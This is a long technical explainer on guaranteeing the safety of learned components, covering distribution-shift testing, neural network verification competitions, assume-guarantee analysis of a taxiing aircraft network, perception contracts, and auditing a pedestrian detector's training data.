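The domain adaptation bound is also expensive to compute. Every known algorithm for its divergence takes exponential time, even for simple classes of functions. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore changed the task. Their algorithm receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. It then either rejects the new data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. In the basic version, some unknown function f from a known class gives the correct label in both places. The algorithm must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

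- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of the new distribution.
- Completeness: if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The theorems hold for any distribution of new inputs, but only if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions).

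The main technique compares moments, which are averages of products of input values. For images, the first moments are the average brightness of each pixel, the second are the average products of two pixels' brightness, and so on up to some degree k. If any moment of the new data differs noticeably from the same moment of the training data, the algorithm rejects the new data. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer.

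This works for a function f that lies between two polynomials, one never above f and the other never below it, if the average squared gap between them is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the new data has matching moments, the average squared gap must be small there too, and a polynomial that fits f on the training data must also stay close to f on the new data.

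The table gives the main results of Klivans and colleagues for inputs with d values each. A halfspace is a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. "Exact" means some function in the class labels every input correctly, and "noisy" means this isn't required. The exponents omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class of functions | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
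|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, a family that includes Gaussians | Noisy | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Exact | d^(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or random ±1 values | Noisy | d^(1/ε²) |
| Regions bounded by ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or random ±1 values | Noisy | d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random ±1 values | Noisy | d^(log(s/ε)) |

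With 100 inputs and an error target of 10%, the running time is about 40,000 steps for the second row and 10^200 for the third. For some classes, certifying accuracy is provably much harder than learning. Ordinary algorithms can learn convex sets under a Gaussian in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, but any algorithm that also meets the two conditions needs time that grows exponentially in d.

When labels are noisy, the guaranteed error again depends on λ. It is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. The exact version assumes that λ is zero. Such an algorithm can detect relevant changes in the inputs, but in both versions the team must assume something about the labels that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

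### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Rejecting the whole dataset is a blunt response if only a few of the new cases are unusual. In a related model called PQ learning, the algorithm may decline individual cases, as the detectors of unfamiliar inputs in some operating systems do, but it must decline few cases from the training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two models are equally hard if nothing is known about the training distribution. An algorithm that rejects a dataset has detected some difference between old and new inputs, and the paper's construction amplifies that difference until it can be used to sort individual cases.

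The result also implies that, without assumptions about the training inputs, an efficient algorithm for halfspaces would solve the problem of learning DNF formulas (lists of alternative conditions, such as "A and B, or C and not D"), which had been open for decades when the paper appeared. Halfspaces are about the simplest classifiers in use, so some knowledge of the training distribution seems necessary. But an algorithm can handle halfspaces efficiently for any training distribution if, before it sees the new data, it can request labels for inputs it chooses.

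Progress has been faster where the training distribution is known. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a region of inputs that is much more common in the new data than in the training data, and declines the cases in it. For DNF formulas of size s over random ±1 inputs, this reduces the running time from about d^√s to d^(log² s). But the paper also cites a limit on any such method when labels are noisy. In some simple examples, if the best joint classifier is wrong on a fraction q of the training cases, the algorithm must either make errors or decline cases at a rate of the order of √q. If q is 1 in 10,000, that rate can be on the order of 1%.

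The November 2026 paper by Stavropoulos tightens the guarantee. The usual bound for noisy labels adds λ to the lowest training error in the class. If that error is 1% and no shift has occurred, the bound is still 3%, because λ counts the same 1% twice, once for the training data and once for the new inputs. The new approach looks for a classifier h that disagrees with each function f in the class on the new inputs at most ε more often than f is wrong on the training data. If some f is accurate on both the training data and the new inputs, h must agree with it on nearly all the new inputs and so must be accurate too. The bound is then λ plus ε. The paper also proves that a large family of algorithms, including gradient descent, needs time at least d^(c/ε) for halfspaces under a Gaussian, where c is a constant, so part of the running time is inherent in the task.

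### How far this is from a deep network

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, and its results are the closest to practice. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For deeper networks it can grow very quickly. For the most general class the paper covers, with k units in the first layer, t layers of weights and an error target of ε, the running time includes a factor of about 2 to the power k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε. With ten units, three layers and an error target of 0.1, this factor is about 10^380. Each further layer doubles the exponent, and ResNet-50, the standard image network in the random-seed experiments, has 50 layers. These figures describe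 the known algorithm and do not prove that every algorithm must be so slow.

The error targets are a separate obstacle. The detector that fails in 0.8% of cases would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.01. Matching the bound of 1 in 10,000 from the clean test run would require ε = 0.0001, and for halfspaces with noisy labels the exponent in the table would then be about a hundred million.

The algorithm for neural networks also fits its own model, using a form of polynomial regression, and the guarantee applies to that model rather than to a network somebody has already trained. A car maker with a finished detector would need a different theorem. An earlier result that Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues build on comes closer, since it applies to any classifier, including a deep network. An engineer would compare the moments of the old and new inputs, and the averages of each moment multiplied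 by the classifier's answer. If both match, the error on the new data is at most about the training error plus λ. But λ here is defined using a class of simple functions that fit between low-degree polynomials, so the bound is useful only if one of those functions labels both sets of images accurately. Nobody has found such a function for recognising pedestrians in raw camera images.

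## What formal proofs establish about learned components

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Unlike a statistical bound, it does not depend on how often each input occurs in use. Engineers already rely on such proofs for conventional aircraft software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe several tools that work together. Frama-C proves that individual functions meet their written contracts, but assumes that the code has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée, which can analyse programs of a few million lines, looks for those errors. CompCert, a compiler that has itself been proved correct, ensures that the machine code behaves like the source code as long as the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also checks.

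Each of these tools has explicit assumptions that another tool checks. With a learned component, engineers can prove a good deal about the network's calculations and about the controller and vehicle around it, but they have no comparable tool for checking the assumptions that connect the network to the world.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. It uses 45 networks. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter, such as the distance between two aircraft and their speeds, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

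Every input is a physical quantity, so engineers can write down properties that the network should have. For example, the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property applies across a range of distances, angles and speeds, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. A proof of it therefore rules out every learned assumption that would violate it within that range, including assumptions nobody has thought of.

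In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties with Reluplex, a solver they had written for the purpose. Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. If the signs of all the sums were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations of signs. Reluplex avoided most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

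Most current tools work with bounds instead. They calculate how large or small each neuron's value could be, layer by layer, and divide the problem only where these bounds are too loose. Take a tiny network that computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2, and suppose the property is that y is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these bounds allow y to be as low as −1. That is too pessimistic, because no single x produces both extremes. The tool therefore splits the range at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is zero, so y can't be negative. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y can't be negative there either. The two halves together prove the property for every x in the range.

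Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases. In the other 47 they found a counterexample, an encounter in which the network violates the property. Written properties are useful even when the network violates them, because engineers get a specific case to examine.

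The ten properties are not a full specification of collision avoidance. The proof also assumes the five input numbers are correct, so it does not cover errors in the sensors that supply them.

### What a robustness proof covers

Engineers cannot write such a property for pedestrians in camera images, so researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ from the dataset, with its label c, and choose a small number ε. The network f is locally robust at x₀ if

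f(x) = c for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

where i runs over all the colour values in the image. If ε is 2/255, each value can rise or fall by at most two steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The dataset now serves as the specification. Its images determine where the property applies, and its labels determine which answer counts as correct. If no image shows a person lying in the road, no proof covers that case. If an annotator labelled a pedestrian as background, a successful proof shows that the network reliably classifies that pedestrian as background.

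The region around each image is also very small. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, some values at the edge of the coat change by 160, which is 80 times the permitted change. The proof no longer applies, although a person would hardly notice the difference. One benchmark in the competition uses camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre instead of independent changes to each pixel.

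Engineers could run the same calculation on each new image from the road, but without a label for the image, they could show only that the network's answer is stable. A detector that depends on upright posture might give a stable answer and still miss a fallen person.

Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify. The images are small; CIFAR-10, for instance, contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The table's fourth column gives the share of test images on which the network is correct and a tool has proved that it stays correct throughout the region.

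| Images | ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The network trained for the larger CIFAR-10 regions is much less accurate even on unaltered photographs. The 66.0% figure is also a test result. Each proof is certain within its own region, but the share of future images that will have such a proof is estimated from 10,000 test images. That estimate depends on the same sampling assumption as any other error rate.

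Some researchers use a second network to describe more realistic changes to the input. In one benchmark, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and produces slanted versions of it, and the proof covers every version it can produce from a given range of settings. Another benchmark joins a network that generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance to one that estimates the distance from that image. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to five numbers, which an engineer can use to state a meaningful property. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and the generator learned to produce them from data, so if it never generates a vehicle in fog, the proof does not cover that case.

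### The current scale, and how far to trust a verdict

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks in 24 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 checks, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code over two months, came second with 3,108.

The tools did best on networks with few inputs or simple structures. Seven of them settled all 62 checks on Collins Aerospace networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of these checks resemble those for ACAS Xu because they require the prediction to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in stated ranges. On a set of CIFAR-100 photographs from which contributors had removed the easy cases, the best tool settled 160 of 200 checks. On a set chosen to include very hard cases, it settled 38 of 60.

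The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights, but it accounts for only 18 checks, some of which alter a single pixel. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 weights each. The closest network to a pedestrian detector is a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object when the pixels change slightly. The competition shows rapid progress on well-defined calculations, but even complete success on this benchmark would be little evidence of how a detector handles unusual pedestrians.

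A tool's verdict is also weaker evidence than a proof that someone else can check. To show that a property fails, a tool must supply an input that anyone can run through the network. The competition does not yet require similar evidence that a property holds, although the organisers list this as a long-term goal. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake can go unnoticed. Two benchmarks reduce this risk by using problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Rounding is another difficulty, because many of the algorithms are designed for exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds numbers.

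### Working backwards from the taxiway

Proofs about a network alone do not show whether the vehicle is safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead left out the network, analysed the rest of the system, and calculated what it needs from the network.

One example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

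The method belongs to assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving a property of one part of a system on the assumption that the other parts behave in a stated way. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's movement, and let M₂ be the camera and the network. The rule is

- M₁ is safe whenever assumption A holds;
- M₂ always satisfies A;
- therefore M₁ and M₂ together are safe.

Normally an engineer has to propose the assumption A, but Păsăreanu and colleagues compute it from M₁. Their method finds the weakest assumption, which rules out only behavior that could lead to a violation. A network satisfies this assumption if and only if it always keeps the aircraft safe.

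The smallest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (pointing left, straight and right), so the network can give nine estimates. The controller steers towards the centre line. For example, it turns right if the estimate is "left, straight" and goes straight if it is "left, pointing right". In the model, an aircraft that is pointing straight and turns right moves one position to the right and ends up pointing right. A left turn then straightens it, but if it goes straight instead, it moves one more position to the right.

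The calculation has six steps:

1. Check the model with perfect estimates. Any violation at this stage is a fault in the controller. There was none.
2. Allow the estimates to take any value, wherever the aircraft really is, and mark as an error every case in which it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
3. Choose what the assumption may refer to, and hide the rest. For a monitor that has to work during taxiing, only the estimates are available, so the true position is hidden.
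4. Work backwards from the errors. If a situation can lead to an error through a step that the network cannot influence, mark that situation as an error too.
5. Merge situations that someone who sees only the estimates could not tell apart. If any of the merged situations is an error, treat them all as errors.
6. Treat sequences that the system can never produce as harmless, then delete the errors and every step that leads to them. The remaining sequences of estimates form the assumption.

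For the smallest model, the result has seven states. Each corresponds to one situation that the aircraft can be in.

| True position and heading | Commands that the estimate may lead to |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight (start) | Any |
| Right, pointing right | Turn left |
| Right, straight | Go straight or turn left |
| Centre, pointing left | Go straight or turn right |
| Left, pointing left | Turn right |
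| Left, straight | Go straight or turn right |
| Centre, pointing right | Go straight or turn left |

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre of the taxiway and pointing straight, but the network estimates that it is pointing left. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right-hand side, pointing right. It is still on the taxiway, but now only a left turn is safe. The controller will turn left if the next estimate is the true one, "right, pointing right", or either of two wrong ones, "right, straight" and "centre, pointing right". The estimate "centre, straight" would send the aircraft off the taxiway.

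In the original units, this means that when the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, the network can miss either the displacement or the angle, but must not miss both. Engineers can test this on single images, and it is more lenient than requiring an accurate estimate. The project's industrial partner uses such statements to help decide what to require of the network.

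### How large the assumptions are, and how often the network breaks them

The assumption stays small when the model divides the taxiway more finely.

| Position intervals | Possible estimates | States in the model of M₁ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

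The number of weights in the network does not affect these figures, because the calculation does not use the network's internals. A reviewer could read an assumption with seven states and object to it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then measured how often the real network would break the assumption. They ran it on 11,108 images, recorded how often each true position and heading produced each estimate, and put these rates into a probabilistic version of the model. They also added a monitor that stops the system at the first forbidden estimate. With the monitor, the aircraft in the model never left the taxiway or turned too far. The probability of a forbidden estimate still approached 1 as the journey grew longer, but it rose more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

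The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish imply that an aircraft starting in the centre has a 7.7% chance of a forbidden estimate within the first two estimates and about a 49% chance within ten. Most of the danger comes from particular situations. The network reports the right position 96.2% of the time when the aircraft is in the centre, but only 31.9% of the time when it is on the left, where all the wrong reports place it in the centre. This pattern would be expected if the training data came mostly from aircraft near the centre line, but they do not give the cause.

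The proof also relies on the model of how the aircraft moves. In the small model, the aircraft starts at a known point and each command has exactly one result, so its position can be calculated from the sequence of commands. A monitor that receives only estimates can therefore still identify the dangerous ones. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or a slipping wheel could put the aircraft somewhere else. But this assumption is explicit, and engineers can measure how an aircraft responds to steering.

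### Perception contracts

The taxiing assumption lists permitted sequences of estimates. A perception contract instead states how wrong an estimate may be in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that assigns a set of acceptable estimates, M(x), to every true state x. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
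- Correctness: the controller keeps the vehicle safe whenever the estimate lies anywhere in M(x).

Suppose a contract allows the estimated gap to the car in front to be up to 5 metres too short or 3 metres too long. If the true gap is 30 metres, the set of allowed estimates, M(x), runs from 25 to 33 metres. Engineers can establish correctness by analysing the controller and proving that it brakes in time for every estimate in that set. Conformance, meaning that the actual estimates stay within the set, depends on the network, the camera and the weather, so researchers check it against recorded data.

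Earlier work used contracts to verify systems before operation, for tasks such as lane keeping and landing a drone. While a car is driving, its software does not know the true state and cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore run the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, they find all the true states that could have produced it. In the example, an estimate of 30 metres could come from any gap between 27 and 35 metres. The software picks the most dangerous possibility, 27 metres, and passes that to the controller. They prove that the car stays safe if the network conforms to the contract and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. (The proof also requires a controller that is safe with perfect estimates.)

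They tested this in a driving simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from another car. Three roads, six types of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe when the controller received the true values. With estimates from the camera networks, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, including every scenario with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the journey time. In the other 12, the software's set of possible states did not include the true state, so the proof did not apply.

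Those possibilities came from a second neural network. Miao and colleagues trained it on data from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather conditions, and its set of possible states contained the true one in 91.2% of the test cases. This network can also contain learned assumptions. If its training data never included a low sun, it might output too few possible states when the sun is low, and the proof about the controller would not reveal this. The method also relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most, so, like an experiment that varies only the factors on a list, it can miss the effects of factors nobody named.

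The correction prevented most of the failures with few drawbacks, so the results are encouraging as an engineering improvement. They are much weaker as a safety guarantee because the guarantee depends on conformance, which failed in nearly 9% of the test cases.

### One probability for safety and another for fit

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on contracts did not examine what happens when the images in use differ from those used to build the model. Their method gives one probability that the system is safe according to the model, and another that the model fits a new environment.

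The method divides the system's possible states, such as positions and speeds, into small tiles. For each tile, it records how often the network gives each estimate and calculates an interval for the true rate. For example, if 20 of 200 estimates on a tile are one step too far to the left, the true rate probably lies between about 6% and 15%. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each step from one state to the next has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

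A program called a model checker then searches these ranges for the combination that makes the system least safe. This gives a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability of a safe run in the original environment. The bound holds with a confidence level that the team sets when it calculates the ranges.

For a new environment, the team collects fresh pairs of true states and estimates. From these it calculates the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. If the error in the illustration occurred 40 times in 200 instead of 20, the probability for that tile would be only a few per cent. The combined statement is

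Pr [ Pr(a run in the new environment is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

This has the nested form that Li and colleagues recommend for stating uncertainty. The outer probability explicitly quantifies the assumption that the new environment resembles the old one.

Widening the intervals makes a new environment more likely to fit the model, but it also lowers the guaranteed safety, because the model checker then has to allow for worse error rates.

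### Results in the two case studies

The first case study is a simulated agent that must reach a target in a square field without hitting two barriers. It knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the target's. From ten starting points, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% to 84%. This guarantee was very cautious, since the agent succeeded in every run across four sets of 1,000 in the unchanged environment. The median probability of fit in those sets was between 65% and 78%.

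Peper and colleagues then shifted the estimates of the target by between 2.45 and 3 units, in a field 12 units wide. The agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The probability of fit fell to zero in all ten cases, so the method detected every shift in this test. The team left out smaller shifts because it could not say conclusively whether those environments lay outside the model, and such cases are the hardest for an engineer to judge.

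The guarantee also depends on tile size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. A low guarantee can therefore reflect a crude model as much as an unsafe system. The main analysis gave only 69% to 84% with half-unit tiles, so the two analyses must have differed in some other way.

The second case study is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed success probability of 99.91% for two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near its top speed, and at that speed it would arrive within about four steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about the difficult part of the task. Peper and colleagues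 tested the fit only on new data with the same level of image noise, so the case study does not show how the method responds to a changed environment.

Peper and colleagues report each probability of fit as a median over the tiles because some tiles had very little data. Their theorem requires the whole model to fit, which is a far stronger condition than a high median. The target-reaching model has 576 tiles, so even if each tile independently had a 99.9% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be only 56%.

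The method also needs examples from the new environment labelled with the true states. With 1,000 complete runs, a team could instead count the successes. In the unchanged environment, that count supports a success rate of at least 99.5%, a stronger result than the model gives. The indirect method would be more useful where failures are expensive. To avoid crashes, for example, engineers could record a camera network's estimates while a person drives, then calculate how the automatic controller would perform.

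### Errors that last from one image to the next

Working backwards from the vehicle could also give a precise requirement for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. At 70 km/h, about 2.6 seconds pass between the detector's first image of a standing pedestrian and the last moment the car can still stop in time. At an illustrative ten images per second, the detector receives about 26 images in that period. If one detection is enough to start the brakes, and ignoring delays, the car stops in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of them.

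"The detector never misses the same pedestrian 26 times in a row" is an explicit assumption about the detector's outputs. This is a real improvement on "the detector works on the road", which is too vague to check. It is also a much weaker assumption than perfect accuracy. If the detector missed half of all pedestrians in single images, and the misses were independent, it would miss the same pedestrian 26 times in a row only once in about 67 million encounters.

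But learned assumptions make misses depend on one another. If the detector recognises only upright people, it will miss someone lying in the road in all 26 images, because the person's posture stays the same. Average accuracy on single images gives almost no information about this risk.

The probabilistic models make a similar independence assumption. In the taxiing model, the chance of each wrong estimate depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading. Peper and colleagues treat the environment as a fresh random draw at every step. But fog or a wet surface can last for a whole journey, so a model can have the right average error rate for every position and still underestimate how often several errors occur in a row. Wider intervals do not reliably solve this, because an interval around the average may not include the much higher error rate in fog.

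The weakest assumption itself covers every possible pattern of errors and identifies the dangerous ones, so it does not have this problem. But it does not establish whether the network will produce those patterns. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to check this formally, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. Engineers therefore have to run the network on recorded sequences and look for the dangerous patterns, and they can find only those that the recordings trigger.

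## Auditing the dataset as if it were a specification

Running a network on recorded sequences reveals only the errors that those recordings trigger, so engineers need to know what the recordings contain. Banks and Ashmore's comparison with aircraft software suggests that if training data take the place of low-level requirements, engineers can review a dataset much as they would review a specification. They decide in advance what the dataset must contain, then count how often each required item appears.

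### From a safety requirement to a check on the data

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, is small enough to follow from start to finish. Borg and colleagues began with one safety requirement for the whole system: it must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can violate this by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", their term for braking for something else.

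They then wrote a narrow operational design domain so that they could finish a complete safety case. The car travels on clearly marked single-lane country roads surrounded by open fields. It is daytime, the weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The next step was to write requirements for the detector, for example that it must identify pedestrians whatever their size in the camera image. Engineers can't check a set of images against that requirement directly, but size in the image depends on a person's distance and height, and they can list values for both. Borg and colleagues link the requirement to data requirements that the images show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and include every type of pedestrian in the domain.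 A short program can then count the images at each distance.

Labels need their own check. In SMIRK, each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. The simulator draws the boxes, yet one published example has a box that is much too large, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian showed below the arm. When people draw the boxes, a team has to check a sample. If it finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen boxes, it can be 95% confident by the 3/n rule that at most 1% of all boxes are wrong.

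A reviewer who looks only at existing boxes, however, will not find a pedestrian whom nobody boxed. Missing boxes are especially harmful in test data because they hide the detector's failures. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and annotators overlooked 100 of them, all sitting on the ground. If the detector misses those 100 and also 20 of the others, its measured miss rate is 0.2% and its true miss rate is 1.2%. To find the missing boxes, reviewers have to search whole images for people.

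The remaining step is to keep the final test data away from the people who build the model. In Borg and colleagues' project, one company led the model's development, and engineers from another company who had taken no part in development led the verification.

### A coverage table for the pedestrian detector

A detector for real roads needs a wider domain than SMIRK's. Suppose its domain includes adults and children, by day, at dusk and at night, and that it must also recognise people who have sat down or fallen. A team has 30,000 labelled pedestrians and sorts them by these three factors. (The figures are illustrative.)

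| | Adult, upright | Adult, sitting or crouching | Adult, lying | Child, upright | Child, sitting or crouching | Child, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 19,420 | 310 | 12 | 2,150 | 95 | 0 |
| Dusk | 4,300 | 40 | 0 | 390 | 6 | 0 |
| Night | 3,180 | 22 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the counts look adequate when each factor is considered separately. The dataset has 2,713 children and 3,277 people at night, and only the 15 people lying down stand out as too few. Coverage looks worse when the factors are combined. Five of the 18 combinations have no examples, and only 72 of the children appear at night.

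A data requirement turns this impression into a pass or a fail. The team might require 300 independent examples in every cell, because 300 tests without a failure would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in that cell. Twelve of the 18 cells have fewer than 300.

Each further factor multiplies the number of cells. With four kinds of weather, four ranges of distance and three degrees of concealment behind other objects, the 18 cells become 864, and 300 examples in each would take 259,200 pedestrians. Collecting more footage of the same kind would be slow. The dataset has three adults lying in the road at night, so at that rate the team would have to label three million pedestrians to find 300.

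The team can instead stage the missing scenes with dummies or generate them in a simulator. It can also narrow the domain, as Borg and colleagues did when they required SMIRK to recognise only people in upright poses. Narrowing the domain removes the empty cells from the audit, but people will still sometimes fall in the road, so something other than the detector has to protect them.

### The four properties in AMLAS

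SMIRK's data requirements follow AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues' guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems. Developers who use AMLAS write requirements for four properties of the data.

| Property | What the requirement concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data match the intended setting | X-rays come from the types of machine that UK hospitals use |
| Completeness | Whether the data cover the listed ranges of conditions | Road images include sunlight, cloud, headlights on country roads and urban street lighting |
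| Accuracy | Whether labels and measurements are right | Annotators mark a pedestrian's position at the edge nearest the road |
| Balance | How many examples there are of each kind | Patient records include enough women as well as men |

The first example is relevant to the chest X-ray studies. A team required to list the permitted machines would have had a reason to compare images from Mount Sinai's different scanners, though it might still have missed that some had black and white reversed.

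To illustrate completeness, Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, there are 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the dataset has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so developers must record which combinations are missing and explain why the system is safe without them. Developers must also justify how they divide continuous quantities, such as brightness, into levels.

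This produces several documents. One contains the data requirements and another justifies them. A log records the decisions made while collecting, cleaning and adding to the data, and a validation report compares the resulting data with the requirements.

The safety argument then rests on the claims that the data requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. Counting images supports only the second claim. To support the first, Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis, and they state that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model.

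A detector may learn more from a balanced dataset, in which rare situations are common, but a failure rate measured on such data does not estimate the rate on the road unless engineers reweight it by an operational profile. Teams therefore need to decide which purpose each dataset serves. SMIRK's designers chose a mix of 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children for the pedestrians in their dataset. They based these shares on deaths in Swedish pedestrian accidents (57%, 31% and 12%) but raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias.

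### SMIRK's data and test results

Borg and colleagues generated their images with scripts. Each of eight human figures appears in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In most, the figure crosses the road at one of four speeds and one of seven angles, from one of ten starting distances. In the rest, it moves along the road, towards the car or away from it. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes such as cubes and cones, which the system must not mistake for people.

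The verification set has 208,884 images. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover together. A pedestrian detected with a badly drawn box therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right.

SMIRK has a second network, an anomaly detector, which is meant to reject objects unlike those in the training data. It compresses the part of the image around a detected object and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, SMIRK ignores the detection. The table gives the results with and without this step.

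| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

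The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector corrected this but caused more misses. The largest error in estimated position was 12.8 centimetres, well within the 50-centimetre limit. Borg and colleagues concluded from these figures that the component met all its requirements. The 93% limit comes from an example in AMLAS. They checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but a reviewer cannot trace it to a braking distance or an acceptable number of injuries.

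They also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and its speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second, a surprisingly small drop given that the car had about a second to brake. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes.

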